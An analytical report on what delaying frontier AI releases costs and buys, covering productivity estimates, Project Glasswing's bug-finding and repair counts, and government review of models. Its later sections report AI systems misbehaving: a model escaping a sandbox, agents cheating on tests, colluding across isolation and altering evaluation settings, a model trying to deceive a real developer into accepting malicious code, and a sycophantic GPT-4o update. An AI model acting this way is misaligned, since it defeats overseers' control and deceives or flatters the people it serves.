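Neither number includes any gain in efficiency. Furman believes AI has begun to raise productivity slightly but calls the signs "debatable and not large". If a developer held back a finished model for six weeks, users would not lose the 0.6%, because the builders would still get paid. A delay could reduce growth indirectly if it frightened investors. In Furman's simulation, an end to both booms would reduce growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second.

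According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in US nonfarm businesses rose by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. It has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle. The average since 1947 is 2.2%, so recent growth is faster than in the 2010s but close to the long-run average.

Some economists see an effect of AI in these figures. In February, Ma (2026) reported the view that firms were entering a "harvest phase" after productivity growth doubled in 2025, in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. Alex Imas had written that the gains found in individual studies were not yet visible in national data, but he changed his mind in March after a large upward revision, as he explains in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*.

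The timing of the recent improvement in productivity growth suggests that AI did not cause most of it. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve, concludes that AI's effect on national productivity had been small so far and that the improvement mostly began before generative AI spread. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"; Feng, 2026) reports that Furman told a Chinese business news outlet in July that AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. Growth of 2.3% a year instead of 1.5% adds up to more than five points over that period, so by that estimate AI would account for roughly a tenth of the improvement.

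The US national accounts have no separate entry for AI, so researchers have to infer its effects by comparing industries that use it more with those that use it less. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, a study by government economists, made this comparison and found in its main model that AI raised productivity. The evidence was weaker under different assumptions about when AI had become widespread.

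### Why the gains come late

Firms often have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology, as factories did when they switched to electricity. Rinehart (2026) explained in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee that older factories were built around one large engine that drove all the machines through belts. Manufacturers who redesigned the building could put each machine in the most convenient place, while those who only replaced the engine gained much less.

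Reorganising can make productivity fall before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, illustrates it with a diagram based on work by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. In a hypothetical firm, 100 workers produce $15 million a year. In the first year, four of them stop their usual work to redesign procedures around AI, and output falls by 4%, to $14.4 million. In the second year, all 100 do ordinary work, and the new procedures raise output to $15.9 million, 6% more than at the start. The four workers produced something valuable in the first year, but official statistics show a drop and then a rise because they don't count new procedures as output.

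A researcher who measured only the first year would conclude that AI had made the firm less productive. Delay would also look beneficial, because a firm that started a year later would not yet have had the drop. Measurements taken soon after a release can therefore badly understate how much productivity a firm loses by delaying.

Furman divides firms into three groups. Some have become less productive because they hired people to work out how to use AI and haven't yet succeeded. Most haven't started using it on a large scale. Perhaps 10% have worked out how to use it and have gained a great deal. Furman told Feng that firms use only a small part of what existing models can do, so productivity would keep rising even if the models never improved again. If so, most firms could spend a six-week delay learning to use the models they already have.

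But some obstacles are outside the firm. Baslandze and colleagues report that finance executives whose firms had not invested in AI gave four main reasons: immature technology, untrained workers, privacy concerns and uncertainty about what AI could do. A better model could help with the immature technology and perhaps the uncertainty, but it would not train workers and would do little about privacy.

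Checking can also become a bottleneck, which reduces the value of a new model. Suppose a report takes six hours to write and four to check. A model that cuts the writing to one hour reduces the total from ten hours to five. A better model that halves the writing time again saves only another half hour. If it also made few enough mistakes to cut checking to two hours, it would save two hours more. For many firms, the reliability of a new model may therefore matter more than its speed.

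Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) makes the fullest argument that AI will spread slowly whatever developers do. It argues that people, organisations and institutions can change only so fast, and that the most important uses will take decades to spread. Hospitals and power companies, for example, have good reasons not to rely on a system until they understand how it fails. On this view, releasing a system a few weeks earlier or later has little effect on how fast AI spreads.

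This conclusion also assumes that firms can prepare before the release. If hospitals begin a ten-year process only when a particular model comes out, a six-week delay in its release delays the whole process by six weeks. The assumption seems reasonable for most models, because a firm can organise its data, train its staff and decide who checks the output while using the previous version. It is less reasonable for a model that does something quite new, since a firm can't easily redesign its work around an ability it has never seen.

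### Whether agents will spread faster

Agents could remove some of the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies. A factory owner had to buy motors and rebuild the factory, but an agent can work with a firm's existing software and write some of the programs needed to connect systems. Firms also rent AI instead of buying machines. Baslandze and colleagues found that extra equipment and other capital accounted for only about 15% of the productivity gains that firms expected in 2026, and that small firms spent 65% of their AI budgets on subscriptions, services and training. A firm with a subscription can switch to a new model without waiting for old equipment to wear out.

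Firms do switch AI providers quickly. According to the FRED Blog, the share of Ramp's customers paying for Anthropic's products grew sharply in early 2026, and by October it was larger than the share paying any other company that Ramp tracks. The rollout at Microsoft suggests that keen users can benefit within weeks, since engineers who adopted command-line agents in January were merging more code in February.

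Software is probably the easiest case, however. Programmers choose many of their own tools, and they can test an agent's work automatically. A bank that wants an agent to approve loans has to satisfy its regulators and limit what the agent can do with customers' money. Sixty-four percent of adopters changed nothing about their business, which may mean either that firms can use AI without reorganising or that they have barely begun to use it. The small gains that executives reported make the second explanation more likely for the period before 2026.

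If agents spread quickly, release dates will matter more. A firm that has already rebuilt its work around an agent has little left to prepare, so it can benefit from a better model on the day of release. The loss from a delay therefore grows as more firms reach that stage. Programmers are closest to that stage, but Hua found no clear increase in their finished work when they moved to a newer Claude model.

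### What a three-month delay would cost

The executives' forecast allows a rough estimate of what firms would lose if AI's effects arrived later. Suppose the expected 1.4% comes evenly over 36 months, or about 0.039% a month. If everything happens three months later, output per worker at any date on the path is lower by

3 × 1.4%/36 ≈ 0.12%

For a worker who produces $150,000 a year, this is a loss of about $15 a month. If the gains level off at 1.4%, the delayed path catches up after 39 months, and the total loss is 1.4% of three months' output, or $525 per worker. For 100 million such workers, the loss would be more than $50 billion.

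National statistics could not confirm such a loss. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that productivity grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026 (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), then raised the estimate to 2.4%. That revision of 0.3 percentage points was more than twice the effect of the delay.

Delaying a single model would cost much less than $525, because that figure is for a three-month halt to everything, including the training and reorganisation that firms could continue with existing models. Suppose half of the 1.4% comes from better models and half from better use of existing ones. If developers release a new model every three months, each of the twelve released during the 36 months will add about 0.06%. Releasing one of them three months late then costs 0.06% of three months' output, or about $22 per worker.

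The $22 figure also assumes that later models still arrive on time. If the delay also pushed back every later model by three months, the loss would be half the original estimate, or about $260. A pause in training could easily cause such a delay. A developer that withholds a finished model while it continues its research is more likely to keep to its schedule.

Faster growth would make all these figures too low. While the gains are still arriving, the shortfall at any date is roughly the yearly gain from AI times the delay in years. The table applies this to a three-month delay of everything.

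| Forecast | Yearly gain from AI | Shortfall in output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Executives in four countries | 0.47% | 0.12% |
| American executives in the same survey | 0.75% | 0.19% |
| Furman, if AI raises productivity growth from 1.5% to 2.5% a year | 1% | 0.25% |
| American finance executives, for 2026 | 1.8% | 0.45% |
| Productivity growth of 10% a year | 8.5% | 2.1% |

Furman said that people in Silicon Valley hope for growth of 10% a year, though he does not expect it. But if AI began to automate most office work or scientific research, the lower rows would be a better guide than the upper ones, and a three-month delay could cost nearly 20 times as much as the executives' forecast implies. None of the rows includes benefits that don't appear in sales, such as extra years of life for patients who get a better treatment sooner.

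## The record of staged releases, 2019 to 2026

Developers have staged or held back frontier models several times since 2019, mostly because they feared misuse. Delaying one model by three months may do firms little harm, but the delay achieves nothing unless someone uses the time. In the best-documented case, a selected group of defenders used Claude Mythos Preview to find software flaws before the public could buy a similar model.

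### GPT-2 and the first Claude

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, in February 2019 but released only the smallest of its four versions because it worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations cheaply. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, almost nine months after the announcement. In the meantime, OpenAI shared the larger versions with selected researchers, who studied how convincing the text was and whether software could detect it.

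Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, and the version half its size scored 6.72. The smaller version had been public since August, so delaying the full model for the last few months held back only a slightly more convincing model. Two researchers from Brown University had also published their own copy of the full model in August. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which could mean that people had used the delay to prepare or that there was little to prepare for.

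Anthropic has said that it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, to avoid speeding up the race for more capable models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic had often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The 2022 delay fits that description, but the public had a comparable chatbot within about eight months of Claude's training.

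### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it was too powerful for general release. In tests the model had found thousands of unknown software flaws, some of which people had overlooked for decades. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI*, an early version also escaped a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), got onto the internet and emailed the supervising researcher to report its success.

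Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing. The partners, which included Microsoft, Cisco and Cloudflare, looked for flaws in software that much of the world depends on. Anthropic itself used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain.

Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May progress report, that no developer, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. The company expected other developers to have equally capable models soon and wanted the most important defenders to have an advantage before then.

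Anthropic widened access in steps. On 2 June it invited about 150 more organisations to join Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), and a week later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to the public. Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, reports that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing with a separate scheme for vetted security professionals and created three tiers of access. In November, Kovacs (2026) covered the newest version, Mythos 5.2, in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. The partners had a nine-week head start over the public, although only approved users can get the version without the cybersecurity safeguards.

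### What the head start bought

The clearest benefit was to Firefox, Mozilla's web browser. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in it in two weeks (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, 2026). Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth as many as it had fixed in all of 2025. An early version of Mythos Preview then found 271 flaws. According to Mozilla's announcement, Firefox 150 fixed them all (quoted in Schneier on Security, *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, 2026). That version came out in the week of 21 April, seven weeks before Fable 5. Mozilla's technology chief, Bobby Holley, wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively" (TechRepublic, *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic's Mythos AI*, 2026).

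The jump from 22 to 271 is only a rough measure of how much better Mythos Preview is. Mozilla had more practice by the second search, which may also have covered more code or used more computing power. But the first search had already removed some of the easier flaws, which would make the newer model look worse.

After a month, most of the other partners had also each found hundreds of serious flaws (those rated high or critical), and together they had found more than 10,000. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many fixes as usual. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed in total.

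The figures for open-source software are more complete because Anthropic publishes a running count. The table compares two of these counts. Coopersmith (2026) passed on the first to a security mailing list in May, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gave the second for 2 November.

| Open-source flaws found with Claude | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
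| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 |

Over those 23 weeks, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week, while maintainers repaired about 23 a week. The number of reports without a repair rose from about 1,500 to about 4,460. At their current pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear these, even if no more arrived. The true backlog is smaller because some reports are mistaken. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers and warns that these may include false alarms.

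VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, was more pessimistic. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), it counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. Poireault (2026), reporting on VulnCheck's count in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, wrote that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed.

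Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the gap between 217 and 629 comes mainly from different definitions. Anthropic's 629 includes every flaw for which the maintainer has published a repair, even if the maintainer never answered the report. The 217 are the flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger.

The choice of count also affects the trend. VulnCheck emphasises that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and November. But *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) puts the broader count at 421 in September, so it rose by 208 in about the same time, and repairs were slow but not close to stopping.

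Both counts also leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft found and repaired in their own products. Firefox alone had more repairs than the 217 in the ledger. By November, about one in eight of the reported open-source flaws had been repaired. The share for partners' own software is unknown but probably much higher.

The number of repairs doesn't show how many attacks the head start prevented. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. The number may be low because the repairs came in time or because attackers had little use for most of these flaws.

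### Why repairs lagged behind discoveries

A model can find a possible flaw with some computing time, but protecting against it takes several more steps, most of which still need people. Before a maintainer can start on a repair, someone has to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is, check that nobody has already fixed it and write a report.

Anthropic's May report shows how the numbers shrink along the way:

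- Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 open-source flaws as serious.
- Outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 were serious.
- Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers. Another 827 confirmed ones were waiting for it to report them.
- Maintainers had repaired 75 of the 530.

The last figure is low partly because many reports were only a few weeks old, and partly because maintainers were short of time. They took two weeks on average to repair a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

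Checking was also a bottleneck for Anthropic. In October it introduced a scanner that sends unreviewed bug reports to open-source projects that ask for them (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). Maintainers get warnings sooner but have to do the checking themselves.

The experience of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, suggests how much work checking such reports can take. In the spring, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received five "confirmed" flaws from Mythos Preview. Hours of checking showed that only one was a real vulnerability, and it was minor. According to VulnCheck, of 34 later reports that curl had published, the project had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, rated six as minor and not yet assessed nine. Claude also tends to overstate how serious flaws are. Garrity found that among findings rated by both Claude and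 the maintainers, Claude called 91.5% serious, while the maintainers called 51.3% serious. Checking exaggerated reports takes time that maintainers could spend on dangerous flaws.

A small team of volunteers that can repair three flaws a week will repair 27 in a nine-week head start, whether the model finds 30 flaws or 3,000. A model that finds more flaws will help this team only if it also checks the reports, writes the repairs, or picks out the 27 flaws that attackers would most like to use.

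Organisations can repair flaws much faster in code they own. Anthropic sells a tool called Claude Security that scans a customer's software and suggests repairs. In its first three weeks, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general release, to repair more than 2,100 flaws. By the same date, open-source maintainers had repaired only 97 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to companies repairing their own code. Many organisations could therefore have improved their security without early access to any model, and paying more people to maintain open-source software might have achieved as much as a longer head start.

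The usual disclosure deadline also ran past the end of the head start. In April Anthropic allowed the standard 90 days, so a maintainer who received a report on 7 April could keep the flaw secret until 6 July, four weeks after Fable 5 came out. In November Anthropic announced a cut to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, reports that the change applies from 2027 and that Anthropic made it because AI makes others more likely to find the same flaw.

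The ledger offers some support for that reason. The number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. If other researchers found many of these flaws independently, attackers could have found them too. But the ledger is updated only occasionally and in large batches, so the jump does not show how quickly the duplicates appeared. A shorter deadline also does not increase the number of hours an overworked volunteer can work each week.

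### Fable 5 and its undisclosed restriction

Fable 5 came out on 9 June, 18 days after Anthropic wrote that nobody had strong enough safeguards for a model of this class. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune that the company now felt more confident in its safeguards. Some of that confidence came from classifiers that Anthropic had deliberately made broad.

One restriction caused an immediate dispute. Fable 5 passed some requests about advanced AI development to a weaker model without telling the user (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Anthropic had disclosed this only in a 319-page safety document. A researcher comparing Fable 5 with a rival on such work might unknowingly have tested the weaker model.

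Critics also saw the restriction as a way to hold back other AI researchers. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed instead that the company with the best model should not use it for frontier AI research, but that everyone else should be able to. Anthropic's later plan to wait two weeks before using new frontier models in its own research is a small step toward Howard's proposal.

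Anthropic apologised the day after the release and agreed to tell users whenever it handed a request to Opus 4.8, but it kept the restriction. It said that its terms forbid using Claude to build competing AI systems, and that it did not want foreign adversaries to improve their AI at America's expense. The first reason is commercial and the second concerns security, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each contributed to the decision.

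Two days later, the US government's order led Anthropic to suspend the model for 19 days. The restrictions had made an earlier release possible but had not convinced the government that it was safe.

### GPT-5.6 and approval by customer

On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, a family of three models, but released it only to a small group of partners. The Trump administration had asked for this because of the cybersecurity abilities of the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The request came out of talks with the two White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy. According to Stan, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

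Approval was informal. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI gave the government the names of customers it wanted to include, and the government responded. Customers on the approved list could start using the model, and OpenAI expected to add customers to the list the following week. It hoped to make all three models generally available within weeks and has since released stronger ones.

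Sol did not meet OpenAI's own standard for holding back a model. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, it found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one, so OpenAI placed it below the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its safety framework. Before the preview, the company had used 700,000 hours of chip time to attack its own safeguards, equivalent to running 1,000 chips for about a month. It planned another two weeks of testing by people before general release. It is unclear how much safer the government's request made Sol, since OpenAI might have done the same tests without it.

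The preview also addressed only the danger of misuse. Choosing customers carefully can keep a model away from criminals, but it doesn't stop the model from cheating on the tasks customers give it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, METR caught Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way.

### From improvised requests to a framework

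The executive order of 2 June was supposed to provide a regular procedure for reviews of up to 30 days. The procedure did not exist when OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 a few weeks later, so the company and the government improvised. OpenAI said this kind of approval should not become the "long-term default" and offered to help design a repeatable process.

The government was making separate arrangements with Anthropic. When the government lifted the suspension of Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. According to the Center for AI Safety, the Financial Times reported that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the National Security Agency would help set and monitor the new standards.

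By late July the framework was nearly ready, but Hess (2026) noted in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that basic questions remained open, including how the review would work, which models counted as frontier models and whether participation was really voluntary. The final version was still unpublished in September, so outsiders could not check how these questions had been resolved.

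Developers have good reason to take part in reviews even if the law does not require it. The government had already used its power over exports to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, and a company that refused a review might expect similar treatment. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the result a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the rules were inconsistent and the process hidden from the public. Without published criteria or a right of appeal, officials could favour one company without anyone being able to prove it.

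These objections are mostly about secrecy and arbitrary power, and a published procedure with a firm time limit would address many of them. A 30-day delay would cost only about $7 per worker, based on the earlier estimate of about $22 per worker for holding back one model for three months.

A review before release might even have saved time in June. If government testers had found the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards that Amazon's researchers found, Anthropic could have improved the classifier before customers depended on the model. But this would have required testers as skilled as Amazon's, and the government might have responded by delaying the release further.

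According to CyberScoop, Amodei has since suggested that a new law could let the Commerce Department's centre decide when a pause is necessary. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's November pause

In August OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had critical cybersecurity abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. This was a more serious concern than with Sol, which OpenAI had placed below the critical level. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on public sale by early December, so the slowdown lasted less than four months. The delay it caused depends on when OpenAI would otherwise have released the model.

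At about the same time, Anthropic disclosed that it was heavily using an unreleased model, which it called Model 2, and said the model was noticeably better at many internal tasks. The disclosure shows that a developer can use a better model than its customers have. But Model 2 is not a clear case of a release withheld for safety, because according to the company it was one of many experimental versions that it never meant to sell.

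Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, makes the related objection that policies that only block dangerous releases reduce the danger from customers but do little about theft. A company's research can be stolen and misused even if the company never releases the model, or never builds it.

Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Amodei announced Anthropic's pause on general releases on 30 November. The pause has already delayed some launches. It has no fixed end date and will last until the misuse classifiers improve.

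The six-week delay in the headlines is a separate measure. It applies to the first stage of training Anthropic's next generation of models, which the company has moved from November to January (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

Anthropic has been unusually specific about how it will use the pause. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to work on alignment, security and safeguards, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. It also says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. These figures are Anthropic's own. A useful test will be whether the new classifiers stop attacks that the old ones missed. In early December the pause was only days old, so nobody could yet judge the results.

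Customers have lost little so far, because Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2 only three weeks before the announcement. They will lose more if the pause continues while rivals release better models.

### How quickly rivals caught up

| Model held back | First comparable model elsewhere | Time until then |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version (February 2019) | The copy from Brown University (August 2019) | 6 months |
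| First Claude (spring 2022) | ChatGPT (November 2022) | 6 to 8 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview (7 April 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol, for approved customers (26 June 2026) | 11 weeks |

The last row relies on OpenAI's statement that the model was "competitive with" Mythos on an important cybersecurity test. The model appeared to be slightly behind Mythos 5, the version Anthropic released in June. Around that time, the Chinese security company 360 also announced that it had a tool as capable as Mythos, but a seller's announcement is weak evidence.

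There was no gap for GPT-5.6 Sol, because Mythos 5 already existed. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, five days after Sol's limited preview began. Customers the government had not yet approved for Sol could buy Fable 5 instead, though with its cybersecurity functions restricted.

These times show how long a developer could keep a commercial lead, not how long defenders were ahead of attackers. OpenAI also restricted Sol at first, so its arrival did not immediately help criminals. A model with downloadable weights is a better sign that attackers have caught up, because its users can remove the safeguards. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that such models were four to seven months behind closed ones. If that gap also held for Mythos Preview, an equivalent that anyone could download would have arrived between August and November. Defenders may therefore have had a head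 start of more than nine weeks, if the safeguards on Fable 5 and Sol worked well.

Competition affects how willing developers are to wait. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 pledge never to train a model without adequate safety measures already in place. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it made little sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Yet in November the company delayed its next training run without waiting for anyone else, even though Google had announced a leap by its Gemini models a day earlier and credited AI's help in improving itself. Developers sometimes delay on their own, but so far the delays have been short compared with what safety researchers such as Lifland think necessary.

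### Who benefits from early access

Most of the original Glasswing partners were large organisations, and small software companies had no obvious way to join. OpenAI's approved customers had an advantage over their competitors while the preview lasted.

How unfair early access is depends on what companies do with the model. Mozilla's repairs protected everyone who installed the new version of Firefox. But Anthropic reported that one partner bank had used Mythos Preview to detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, which protected the bank and its customer but not customers of other banks. The case for giving a company early access is therefore stronger when its repairs protect many outsiders than when the access mainly benefits its own business.

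Anthropic reduced the problem by scanning open-source projects itself and admitting more organisations within two months. It could not eliminate the problem, because each additional user also increases the risk of a leak or misuse of the model.

### What would have happened without the delay

None of these cases has a proper comparison. Nobody knows how many attacks would have followed if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. Mozilla would probably have found the same 271 flaws, but attackers could have started looking on the same day. The head start prevented whatever damage they would have done before users installed the repairs, which could be very large or close to nothing.

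Some critics doubt that Anthropic was withholding anything special. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and complains that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding the details. The Firefox comparison is evidence against the first claim, though it is imperfect. The AI Security Institute also reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated cyberattacks from beginning to end. Anthropic accepts that public models can find many flaws but says its model is better at finding the most sophisticated ones and at exploiting them. The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer, although publishing details before the repairs were ready would have helped attackers.

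Anthropic could have run a better test. It found flaws faster than it could report them, so it had to decide which projects to tell first. If it had chosen at random among projects of similar importance, researchers could have compared those that got early reports with those that had to wait. The ethical objection to random selection is weaker than usual, because some projects had to wait anyway.

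Such a test could have measured how much sooner early reports led to repairs. Measuring their effect on attacks would have been difficult, because attackers exploit so few flaws. If attackers normally exploit two in every 442 flaws and early reports halve that rate, researchers would need about 10,000 flaws in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in total by November.

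## Harms after release and harms before it

Delaying a release prevents a harm only if the harm comes from people using the released model and the developer uses the extra time to remove the cause. Few of the best-known incidents of 2025 and 2026 clearly meet both conditions. Some came from changes to models that people had been using for months, and the most alarming happened during safety tests.

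### Two updates that went wrong

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which had been available in ChatGPT for almost a year. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT then had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

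*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why OpenAI's tests failed to catch sycophancy in a model update. The update combined several changes that had each looked good separately. One change used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users to reward the model, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The update did well in the usual behaviour tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and trusted the favourable numbers.

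Another month of the same tests would probably have produced the same favourable numbers. A delay would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to find out what was bothering its testers.

General release revealed the fault within days, as supporters of iterative deployment would expect. But if OpenAI had started with 1% of its users, up to 5 million people a week would have had the update, and their complaints would very likely have exposed the problem too. The earlier small trial failed because it measured whether people liked the answers, which is a poor way to detect flattery. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches over bad behaviour even when user ratings were good.

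In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X. xAI blamed a change to the software that gave Grok its instructions, which had made it echo extremist posts by users. The change was live for 16 hours, and xAI said the underlying model was not at fault. Postponing a new model would therefore not have prevented the posts, but a day spent testing the new instructions might have. xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, the day after the posts.

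A government review of each new frontier model would probably have missed both failures, because neither involved a new model. To catch faults like these, developers need to test updates too, and release them gradually enough to withdraw a bad one before most people have it.

### Criminals and spies

Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and had then threatened to publish it unless they paid, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. In November 2025 the company reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used the same tool against about 30 targets and had broken into a few of them.

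A later release would have postponed these attacks. Whether it would have prevented them depends on how Anthropic used the extra time. The company improved its detection after studying the misuse in both cases, and it might not have built the same defences without that experience. The attackers could also have tried another developer's model.

There is better evidence that safeguards matter for biological weapons. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an October 2026 reply in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "seen and blocked potential attempts" to misuse its models for bioweapons. He also said that trials measuring how much the models help people with biology had produced concerning results. If the attempts were serious, it was right to delay releasing those models until the safeguards were ready. But a blocked request does not show whether the person could have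 made a weapon with the answer, so nobody can say how much harm the safeguards prevented.

Safeguards can also fail long after release. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's own report, says that Anthropic overlooked a gap in one of its classifiers for eleven months. The company then raised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Six more weeks of preparation would not obviously have exposed a fault that nobody noticed in eleven months of use, so regular checks after release would be a better remedy.

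### More than 100,000 software flaws

Researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025 (Clubic, 2026, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

These are discoveries of flaws, not attacks, and many of the flaws had existed for years. Somebody has to find a flaw before anyone can repair it, so a year with twice as many discoveries could leave software safer.

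Although the share of flaws that attackers exploit held steady at 1.4%, the number roughly doubled. It was below 700 in 2025, when there were fewer than 50,000 flaws in total, and about 1,400 in 2026. The damage may have grown by more or less than that, since one flaw can affect ten computers or ten million.

The figures also can't show whether developers released their models too early. Later releases would have slowed both defenders and attackers. To judge the timing, researchers would need to know how many of the 1,400 flaws attackers found with a newly released model and how many they read about after a defender published them.

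### Break-ins during safety tests

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Decoder initially reported that they were trying to steal the test solutions. METR, which investigated in August, thought they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI thought it had isolated from one another, had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI also disclosed that five agents had run commands on its research computers and changed evaluation settings.

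A later release could not have prevented this, and could have made it more likely if OpenAI had used the extra time to run more tests of the same kind.

From 25 to 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models on simulated company networks, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI had connected the models to the internet and turned off their cybersecurity safeguards to measure their full abilities. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and tried to deceive a real software developer into accepting malicious code. The code was rejected, and investigators found no real-world harm, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

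AISI said that it had never before seen "deception of this severity" aimed at a real person without anyone prompting it. But it was not sure when the model understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Out-Law News reported that some commentators suspected incidents like these were publicity stunts, which is hard to believe of AISI because it is a government body with no model to sell.

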